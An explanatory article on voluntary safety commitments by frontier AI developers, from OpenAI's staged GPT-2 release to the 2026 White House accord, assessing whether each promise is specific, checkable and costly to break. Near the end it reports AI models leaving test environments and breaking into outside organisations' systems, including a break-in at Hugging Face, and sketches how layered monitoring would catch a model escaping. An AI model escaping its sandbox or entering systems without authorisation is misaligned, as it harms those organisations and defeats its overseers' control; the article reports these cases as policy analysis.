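# Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers on deploying language models, and the dispute over their credibility

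## What a voluntary deployment commitment is

A voluntary deployment commitment is a public promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer about how it will release its models, made when no law requires it. Since 2022, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have promised to test models before release, forbid certain uses, publish the test results and, in some cases, hold back a model that proves too dangerous. Companies have made these promises individually, jointly and in agreements with governments. People disagree about whether the promises are credible.

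### Language models and their deployment

Most of the promises concern large language models (LLMs), programs that developers train on large amounts of text and that produce text, code or actions in response to instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In the first stage of training, the program predicts the next word of a passage, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, to improve later predictions. A large model has billions of weights, which together store what it has learned. In a second stage, often using human feedback, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The developer then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, perhaps web access, and often a separate filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

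Deployment means making a model available for use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it to include both external deployment, to the public or to private customers, and internal deployment, for the developer's own use. Outsiders know little about internal deployment, and a promise that takes effect on the day of public release does not cover what the company does with the model before then.

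### API access and open weights

A developer that deploys a model externally either lets customers use the model or gives them the model itself. Developers who only let customers use it usually do so through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can still do after release: monitor usage, limit how many requests a customer sends, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and withdraw the model.

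OpenAI (2024) gave an example of these powers in a comment to a United States government agency. It had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using OpenAI's models to assist their operations. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the model on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Such models are often called open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them, since the developer usually keeps the training code and data private. Whoever downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filter, which was part of the product around the model. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but further training on harmful examples can undo them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse,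 Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that even harmless extra training can weaken them by accident. It describes open release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Websites that host the files can take them down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy still has it.

Open weights also bring large benefits. Hospitals and firms can run a model on their own machines and keep sensitive data there, and small language communities can adapt it to their needs. Researchers outside the company can examine the model directly, which makes the developer's claims about it easier to check. But the developer gives up control over the model. Developers who sell API access keep more control and can see requests, though they often have only a narrow view of what customers build with the answers. The largest open-weight models take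 so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them.

Which promises a company can keep depends on how it releases the model. If it offers the model through an API, it can promise to watch for abuse and cut off abusers. It cannot keep that promise for copies of weights it has published, so the promises that matter for those releases are about which tests it runs beforehand and what result would stop the release.

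### How release decisions became public

OpenAI was among the first developers to explain publicly why it was limiting a model's release. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), explained that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. It called this decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss the implications of such models.

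In May 2019 the company turned the delay into a procedure it called staged release. It would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each before publishing the next. It released a version with 345 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August, while selected research partners studied the full model. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91 and the August version 6.72, a small difference that made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full weights. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that, with extra training, GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In November, after others had released larger models, OpenAI released the full weights and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

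That finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could not monitor how people used the copies they downloaded, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. In June 2020 it offered its next model, the far more capable GPT-3, only through an API, which let it see more of how people used the model. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice: the revenue would pay for research, smaller businesses could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by changing who had access. It began with a private beta, a trial for a limited group of customers. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, asking among other things who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse.

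OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and users who had the model play out racist fantasies. An early precaution, a cap on the length of the model's answers, had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI could learn this and change course because it had kept the model on its own computers. That control also let it relax its rules when it chose, and by March 2022 it had dropped the waiting list for access. OpenAI also earned money from the API, so its decision to keep GPT-3 closed does not show how much it would have given up for safety alone.

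Developers still announce release decisions this way. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Such an announcement covers a decision the company has already made, whereas a commitment also covers models that do not yet exist, whose profits and dangers nobody can estimate.

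### Three kinds of commitment

Companies sometimes write principles together. On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all offered language models through APIs, published a joint recommendation on deploying them (OpenAI, *Best practices for deploying language models*, 2022).

Companies also make promises to governments. In July 2023, seven of them made eight commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and public trust, and others joined later. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the newest such promise, an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board review. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

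A company can also write a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and by July the policy had reached version 3.4.

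A company can change its own safety framework alone. To change the text of a joint statement or an agreement with a president, it needs the other parties to agree, though it can disregard either one on its own. A voluntary commitment can also later become a legal requirement. GovAI notes that legislators have drawn on safety frameworks in writing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

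### Three tests of credibility

A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe the company will keep it. This depends on whether the promise is specific enough that the company could break it, whether outsiders could detect a breach, and what consequences the company would face.

The first two questions go back to an argument in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written when AI companies were publishing lists of ethical principles. Brundage, Avin and colleagues observed that outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was living up to its principles. They asked developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence. They drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, and its safety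 publicity contributes little to that trust.

A promise can be fairly specific and still be hard for outsiders to check. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to run a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model. A company either has such a programme or does not, but outsiders cannot easily find out, and the company may have good security reasons for keeping the details to itself. The same document includes a vaguer promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. It is hard to say how much power a team must have for the company to have kept that promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the commitments as written gave no way of deciding whether a company had done enough.

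The idea of "costly signals" comes from the study of signals between states. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to statements or actions that will cause the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through. A company that makes a public pledge risks embarrassment if it backs down, while one that spends money on testing facilities cannot recover it whatever it does later. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. The listener has no way to tell whether such a message is sincere.

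Two invented promises show how the tests work. Suppose a company declares, "We take safety seriously." No act would contradict this, since a company could say it whether it delayed a model for six months or released it the day training finished. Nobody has defined a breach, so nobody can observe one. The promise also puts almost nothing at stake. The public might well call the company a hypocrite after a serious accident, but the accident would have hurt its reputation even without the promise.

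Suppose instead that the company says, "We will publish test results on the day of release." If customers can use the new model and the company has posted no results by the end of that day, it has broken its word, and anyone online can see that. Developers commonly publish such results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, weaknesses and safeguards. But the company has not said which tests it will run or how much detail it will report, and it could call an early launch to selected customers a "preview" and deny that it had released anything. Outsiders also cannot tell from the report alone whether the company left out an embarrassing result.

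Precise wording can make a broken promise visible, but whether the company suffers for it depends on how other people respond. If journalists keep track and large customers insist on the report before they buy, a missed date could hurt the company. If nobody is paying attention, it can post the results three weeks late and lose nothing.

A commitment's credibility is also separate from its value. A company could keep a promise to publish test results on the day of release, even if they were alarming, and still release the model. A promise to withhold any model that fails a stated test would protect the public far more, but it would also be far harder to keep, so outsiders would have a stronger reason to ask whether the company will keep it.

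### Four views of what the promises are worth

Supporters of self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, argue that developers know their models best and can revise a rule faster than a legislature can pass one. Critics reply that social media platforms asked for the same trust, and that the public has little reason to extend it again to an industry with similar incentives. Others attribute the problem to competition. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats this as a collective action problem, in which even a company that wants to keep its word may cut corners if it expects its rivals to do so. Advocates of co-regulation would let companies keep writing much of the detail of the rules but give a public authority the power to enforce them.

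## What the 2022 joint statement says and leaves out

The joint statement of June 2022 is less than 500 words long. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs addressed it to any organisation that develops or deploys language models, and called it preliminary. They based it on their experience of selling access through an API, but hoped it would also help developers who publish a model's weights or use a model only internally. On OpenAI's page for the statement, they wrote that they expected the recommendations to "change significantly over time" and that they would update them with "the broader community".

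That promise of updates is the only firm commitment the companies made about their own future conduct. Everything else is advice to developers in general. The companies did not write that they would follow this advice themselves, though a reader would assume they meant to. The next day, the news site VentureBeat called the recommendations "rather abstract" and pointed out that nobody could really enforce them, even against the companies that had signed.

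### The seven recommendations

The companies grouped seven recommendations under three headings. Under the first, "Prohibit misuse", they said developers should publish usage guidelines that forbid customers from causing material harm, such as through spam, fraud or astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). The guidelines should also name the fields that need extra scrutiny and rule out high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics like race, sex and religion.

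The companies say the developer should then build systems to enforce its guidelines, and they mention content filters, approval of a customer's application before launch, rate limits and monitoring. Rate limits slow down anyone producing spam in bulk. Monitoring means watching for odd patterns, such as a new account that sends thousands of nearly identical requests overnight.

OpenAI already used such methods for GPT-3. In March 2022 it reported that rate limits had the unexpected benefit of helping customers control their spending.

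The second heading, "Mitigate unintentional harm", covers problems such as a recruitment tool that marks down women. The companies recommend evaluating the model comprehensively, reducing bias in the training text and using techniques such as learning from human feedback. In that technique, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI already had a commercial reason to use human feedback, because it had found that customers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models, which it had trained this way, to the original GPT-3.

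The companies also recommended "comprehensive" evaluation, which was harder to do with the tests available. One of them, OpenAI, had reported in March that the existing academic tests often missed the risks it saw in practice. Some measured only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about what a model writes freely.

The companies also say developers should document known weaknesses, such as bias and insecure code, because some harm will remain whatever developers do. They want the documents to include safety advice for particular models and uses. VentureBeat noted that Google's model cards were an existing version of this idea.

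Under the third heading, "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", the companies said developers should build teams with diverse backgrounds and seek broad input, since a model may fail for groups its makers did not think about. Developers should also publish what they learn about safety and misuse, so that other companies can adopt what works. They should treat everyone who works on a model with respect, including the people who read and label text, many of whom work for outside firms. The companies wanted developers to hold those firms to "well-specified standards" and gave one example, letting workers opt out of a given task.

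Read as promises by the three companies, the recommendations fare as follows on the three tests of credibility.

| Recommendation | Could a company clearly break it? | Could outsiders detect a breach? | What would a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish usage guidelines | Yes, by publishing none. The company still decides what counts as "material harm". | Yes. Anyone can look for the page. | Awkward questions from customers and the press |
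| Enforce the guidelines | Only by doing almost nothing, since every method listed is optional | In part. Outsiders can probe a filter but cannot see the monitoring. | Embarrassment if abuse becomes public, with or without a promise |
| Evaluate the model and reduce harmful behaviour | Hardly. The companies name no test and no pass mark. | Researchers can test the released model, but not see what the company tested beforehand. | Lost customers, if the model behaves badly enough |
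| Document known weaknesses | Yes, by publishing nothing. A thin document would pass. | A missing document is obvious. A missing weakness is not, unless someone else finds it. | Damage to reputation if a leak shows that the company knew |
| Build diverse teams and seek broad input | No. There is no measure of either. | Rarely. The company holds the staff records and chooses whom to consult. | Very little |
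| Disclose lessons learned | Only by staying silent | Silence is visible, but a lesson held back is not. | Very little, since silence seldom makes news |
| Treat all workers with respect | The opt-out is specific. "Respect" and "high standards" are not. | Only if workers talk or documents leak | A scandal, and perhaps the loss of a supplier |

The companies set no penalties for ignoring the recommendations, so every consequence in the last column would have to come from customers, journalists or suppliers. Publishing a page of rules is the easiest recommendation for outsiders to check and one of the easiest to follow.

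### What the companies left out

The statement's largest omission is that it sets no condition under which a developer should not release a model. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it readily helps fraudsters. The company trains the model to do so less often, documents the remaining problem, forbids fraud in its usage guidelines and releases the model the same week. It has followed the statement's advice on testing, documentation and rules, even though the released model still helps fraudsters.

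The companies also set no measures of compliance and no deadlines, including for documentation. They did not appoint anyone to check whether developers follow the principles. OpenAI gave an email address for developers who wanted to discuss the principles, but the companies named no body to which a customer or an employee could report a breach.

The advice also fits API access much better than open release. For a developer that publishes its weights, the first heading amounts to written rules that the developer has little means to enforce, and the companies did not say how their advice should change in that case. The statement also omits the theft of weights and models that could help someone build a weapon, both prominent subjects in later pledges.

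One reasonable defence of the loose wording is that developers in 2022 were still finding out which safeguards worked. OpenAI's early cap on answer length had done little to reduce violations, and a joint statement requiring one would have committed three companies to an ineffective rule. But this defence holds only if the companies revisited the statement once they knew more.

VentureBeat suggested another motive. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which the site expected to affect companies worldwide from around 2025, and the statement could be early "soft compliance." Both explanations could be true, since a company can believe in its own advice and also hope that lawmakers will notice it.

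### The endorsements and Stanford's alternative

In one of the five endorsements that appeared with the statement, Anthropic wrote that language models had "significant inherent safety issues" and called the practices an important step in minimising harm. Google described them as a thoughtful step by "these AI providers", which left Google outside the group. Microsoft welcomed "this and other efforts" and wanted companies to keep sharing best practices. John Bansemer, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, called the principles an important contribution to the global conversation.

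VentureBeat thought this support might show an emerging consensus among developers. If so, they agreed that the document was a good start, but none of the endorsers committed in their remarks to following it.

The fifth endorser, Percy Liang, directed Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Foundation models are large models, including language models, that people can adapt to many tasks. Liang also praised the statement as a first step, but wanted academics, companies and civil society to work out more detailed norms together. He argued that "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the outcome.

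*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), published two weeks before the joint statement, proposed a process for developing common norms on release. Liang and colleagues objected to each developer setting its release policy alone. Policies at the time varied widely. Meta and the research group EleutherAI favoured broadly open release, OpenAI offered the public an API, and Google had published only a paper about its largest model. Liang and colleagues wanted common norms because one careless developer could harm everyone, and because developers working separately would each have to discover the same dangers themselves.

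The proposed review board would consider requests for access one at a time. A developer would first announce which models were available and which research it thought most important. A researcher would then submit a two- or three-page proposal covering the goals, the kind of access needed and a plan for managing ethical and security risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would judge the proposal's scientific merit, its importance and the strength of its ethics statement. The board would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the request, and the developer would make the final decision. Norms would build up from these decisions, much as case law does.

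The board would include members from universities, companies and civil society. Liang and colleagues wrote that the public would be unlikely to trust a board dominated by developers, and would be right not to. They also feared that a board without developers would get less done and could lose touch with reality.

This plan had some of what the joint statement lacked. A developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know. Liang and colleagues also wanted developers to release models in stages and to meet conditions before each stage, a proposal with no equivalent in the joint statement. For example, before giving the general public access, a developer should allow time for analysis, and the model should pass a safety standard.

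But the board would have had little direct power over the products the joint statement concerns, because Liang and colleagues limited their proposal to research access and explicitly excluded deployment to customers. A developer could have followed every recommendation and still launched a chatbot without consulting the board. The developer could also have overruled the board, and researchers who needed the developer's goodwill for their next project might have hesitated to criticise it.

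By June 2022 the Stanford centre was concentrating instead on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, according to *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models*, a profile by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Outsiders can use benchmarks to learn how a released model behaves, but benchmarks do not give them a say in whether the company releases it.

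### What became of the statement

The three companies had said they would revise the statement with others, but in August 2026 OpenAI's page still carried the June 2022 text with no note of an update. If they agreed on a new version, they did not publish it there. OpenAI changed its own usage policies several times in those years, and developers made new promises to governments, but neither replaces that revision.

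Within nine months of the statement, OpenAI dropped one of the four enforcement methods, the review of applications before launch. In March 2023 the company made the model behind ChatGPT available through its API, so that other businesses could build it into their products. The announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, lists changes made in response to customer feedback, including "removing our pre-launch review", which OpenAI said was possible because its automated monitoring had improved. A spokesperson added that the company had approved the overwhelming majority of applications anyway.

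The review may have been useful despite its high approval rate. Customers who knew that OpenAI would examine their product may have added safeguards first, and people with bad intentions may not have applied. The announcement gives no figures on what the review had caught or how the monitoring compared, so outsiders could not judge the switch from review to monitoring.

OpenAI recommended application approval in the June joint statement and had removed it by the following March. This did not go against the statement's text, because the companies had written that enforcement "may include" such approval, so any of them could drop it.

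The change put more weight on enforcement after launch. In *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (2024), the Center for American Progress found that outsiders could not tell whether developers were enforcing their terms on API customers. It also described developers' safety requirements for these customers as "almost nonexistent". Someone who came across an abusive product had virtually no easy way to report it to the company whose model it used.

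The think tank also pointed to the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI opened in January 2024. Within two days it held hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots, although OpenAI's new policy prohibited bots dedicated to romantic companionship. The store is separate from the API, so these bots are only indirect evidence about API customers. But a reviewer who looked at each bot before listing it would probably have spotted many of the violations.

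Monitoring also has limits, because some customers do not want the developer to keep their data. Under zero data retention, OpenAI deletes eligible API customers' prompts and the model's answers after processing them, and its staff cannot review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's existing safety systems for these customers checked each interaction separately, while some serious risks may be visible only across several. It previewed a new system intended to close this gap. Businesses have good reasons to want this privacy, but it weakens the monitoring that OpenAI had offered as its reason for ending the review.

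### The workers who labelled the text

A January 2023 investigation in *TIME* magazine bears on the advice about workers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing firm, to label passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI needed the labels to train a detector for such text, and later built the detector into ChatGPT. The workers were therefore helping to make a content filter, one of the safeguards the joint statement recommends.

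About three dozen people in Kenya did the work, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four workers. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and some passages were more than 1,000 words long. All four described lasting mental distress and said counselling sessions were rare and did not help.

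Sama disputed much of this. It said that it asked for 70 passages a shift, that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that they could see licensed therapists individually or in groups. It added that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors' pay.

OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to its detector. It replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI's "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit material and let workers opt out of any task without penalty.

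The labelling began in November 2021, and Sama delivered its last batch in March 2022, before the three companies published their statement. OpenAI therefore did not go against the statement's advice about workers in this case, and may have written it with this experience in mind. In its March 2022 post, OpenAI had called the mental health of people who label toxic text "an industry-wide challenge".

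The Sama case is more useful as a test of the statement's advice. OpenAI says it believed workers already had the right to opt out, the one protection the statement names. The workers complained mostly about pay, workload and counselling, and the statement asks only for "high standards" on these. Workers may also find it hard to use an opt-out. The most junior workers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. When Sama ended the project, it moved most of the workers to other tasks without that bonus, and the others lost their jobs.

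Publicity may have had more effect than any standard. Sama said it cancelled the contracts because OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate project, a request OpenAI attributed to a miscommunication. But Perrigo found that three days after a *TIME* article exposed conditions among Sama's moderators for Facebook, Sama's chief executive told senior staff the firm would wind down its OpenAI work. Four workers recalled managers giving the article as the reason. Outsiders learned about the OpenAI labelling project only because workers talked and documents reached a journalist. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses.

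### OpenAI's reports on misuse

OpenAI has a better record on disclosing what it learns. In its March 2022 post, it admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's training text less strictly than it might have, because it first saw the model as a research project, and that it had been slow to act on some misuse where it lacked a clear policy. It also wrote that it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

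From early 2024 OpenAI published a series of reports, mostly about people it had caught misusing its models. The June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), contains ten case studies, including a probable job scam run from Cambodia and spam comments that apparently came from the Philippines. In a February 2026 report with the same title, OpenAI concluded that the people behind such campaigns usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models. A single developer may therefore see only part of a campaign, so developers have good reason to share what they find with each other.

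More disclosures followed that year. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had promoted a fake "sovereignty" index, as Paganini (2026) reported in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. On 8 October, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a false research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

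Besides listing the accounts, OpenAI checked the Russian operators' claims of success. The operators had used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI compared the boasts in them with public evidence. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for some events they had not caused. But one deception, in which they posed as an education authority in Peru, had led to a public response from a member of the European Parliament.

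*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) noted that OpenAI named none of the outlets that had published the Iranian articles. The disclosure still led journalists to identify some of them. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors at one British outlet, Middle East Monitor, which then took down their author pages.

Case studies cannot show how common misuse is or how much of it the company misses. The first of the Iranian articles that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025, about fifteen months before the report, though its date does not show when the operators began using ChatGPT. The Center for American Progress complained in 2024 that AI developers published no standard reports for outsiders, while most social media platforms reported every quarter. Regular figures on complaints, bans and response times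 would let outsiders compare years or companies.

OpenAI also chooses which cases to describe, and a report about banned accounts shows its safeguards working. The 2022 advice covers lessons about safety as well as misuse, and those lessons would include the company's own errors. But the three companies set no minimum for disclosure, so OpenAI could have stopped after its first report and still claimed to have followed the advice.

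## What companies have promised governments since 2023

Unlike the 2022 joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, the main joint promises companies have made since then were to governments. Companies made them to the Biden administration in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and to the Trump administration in 2026. In December 2026 several of these companies also helped write a set of principles at the invitation of King Charles III.

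### The eight commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

Two of the commitments concern safety. The companies promised red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside a company attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. They listed what the testers should look for, including whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons, hack, control physical equipment or copy itself. They also promised to share information about such dangers with each other and with governments, and to set up or join a forum for developing common standards.

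Two more commitments concern security. The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights by limiting access to staff who need it and running insider-threat programmes. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.

The remaining four commitments are grouped under trust. The companies promised tools, such as watermarks, that let people recognise audio and images made by AI. This promise did not cover text, which most of the companies were best known for generating. They also promised to publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety tests, its weaknesses, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of red-teaming. Finally, they promised to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, and to build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

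The promise to publish a report is the easiest of the eight to check, since a missing report is obvious. But the companies set no date for it, and they would disclose tests of dangerous abilities only as far as they judged responsible. That exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous, but it also lets a company leave out a result that is merely embarrassing. The promise to help with society's large problems is the most difficult to check, since it is hard to imagine how a company could break it.

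The companies' promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of models at that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the time of each release, and the difference matters more each year. If it meant July 2023, the promises cover almost every leading model of 2026. If it meant the time of release, a company that releases the second-best model in the world has not promised to publish a report on it.

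The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They named nobody to monitor compliance with the commitments and set no penalty for breaking them. Researchers later scored the companies' conduct and found that it varied widely.

### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that gave them a way to keep their promise to establish or join a forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical papers on topics such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and what a safety framework should contain. It also helped create a fund of more than $10 million for safety research outside the companies. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share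 information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. This is useful because someone who finds a way round one company's safeguards will probably try it on the others. The public can read the papers but not the warnings that members exchange. The Forum helps companies develop good practice together, but it is a poor substitute for a regulator because it does not license models or fine members who break their promises.

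### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies accepted a condition under which a developer should hold back a model. Neither the 2022 joint statement nor the 2023 commitments had included one. The sixteen included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. A few more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

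Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It would then assess its models against the thresholds before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

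Suppose a company decides that a model poses an intolerable risk if it gives someone with a basic science degree substantial help in making a biological weapon. It tests a new model and finds that it can do this. The company adds a filter, trains the model to refuse, tightens the security of the weights and tests again. If it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it can release the model. The company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot bring the risk below that threshold.

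That is the most demanding commitment in any of these pledges. A company that kept it could lose the whole return on a model that was very expensive to train. But the company controls almost every step that determines whether the commitment applies. It chooses the threshold, designs the test and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The companies agreed that thresholds should take account of input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but they kept the decision for themselves. A company under pressure to release a model would seldom have to break the commitment openly, because it could conclude in good faith that its safeguards were adequate.

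A company could also change its framework. The Seoul text allows this because the science is still developing, but a company that changes its approach is supposed to publish an update and give its reasons. This duty to explain is quite valuable. When Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, outsiders could compare the old and new versions and argue about the reasons, whereas a company with no published framework could have made the same change without anyone noticing.

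The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself how to weigh its secrets against that benefit. The companies promised to share more with governments than with the public. The Seoul text repeats the eight promises of 2023, in nearly the same words, as current best practice. Mistral AI, Samsung and other companies that had never dealt with the Biden White House therefore took on a version of them.

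### The White House accord of September 2026

Sundar Pichai signed the accord of 29 September 2026 for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All six companies had already joined the Seoul commitments.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had made the 2023 and Seoul commitments. Both companies build their own language models and sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. No Chinese developer signed either. That is unsurprising for an agreement with an American president, but it leaves out the makers of many of the most capable open-weight models.

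The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page document that Trump published on Truth Social, his social media site. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but here it means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

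Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
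- An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

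The wording about hacking came after several incidents in which models had hacked systems. Mascellino connects the wording with four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and with testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The best-known incident was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

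Each layer exists because the one before it may fail or have reasons to play down bad news. For example, a model in training might find a way out of its test environment and connect to an outside server. An alarm in the first layer should go off. If it does not, the internal team should discover the gap when it tests the alarm, and have it repaired. The auditor then examines both the alarm and the team's work, and might find that the team tests alarms only on finished models. The directors read the auditor's report and ask the chief executive why nobody was watching the training run.

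Large companies listed on American stock exchanges have a similar system for their accounts. Managers run financial controls, an outside auditor examines them, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditor. But the law requires that audit, a regulator sets standards for auditors and inspects their work, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The accord has the same layers but none of these public safeguards. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may later write common standards for AI audits themselves.

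The accord also lacks the threshold found in the Seoul commitments. As Mascellino describes the four layers, a company must monitor its models and fix the problems it identifies, but it does not have to withhold a model, however dangerous the model is. The company and its board decide what counts as fixing a problem.

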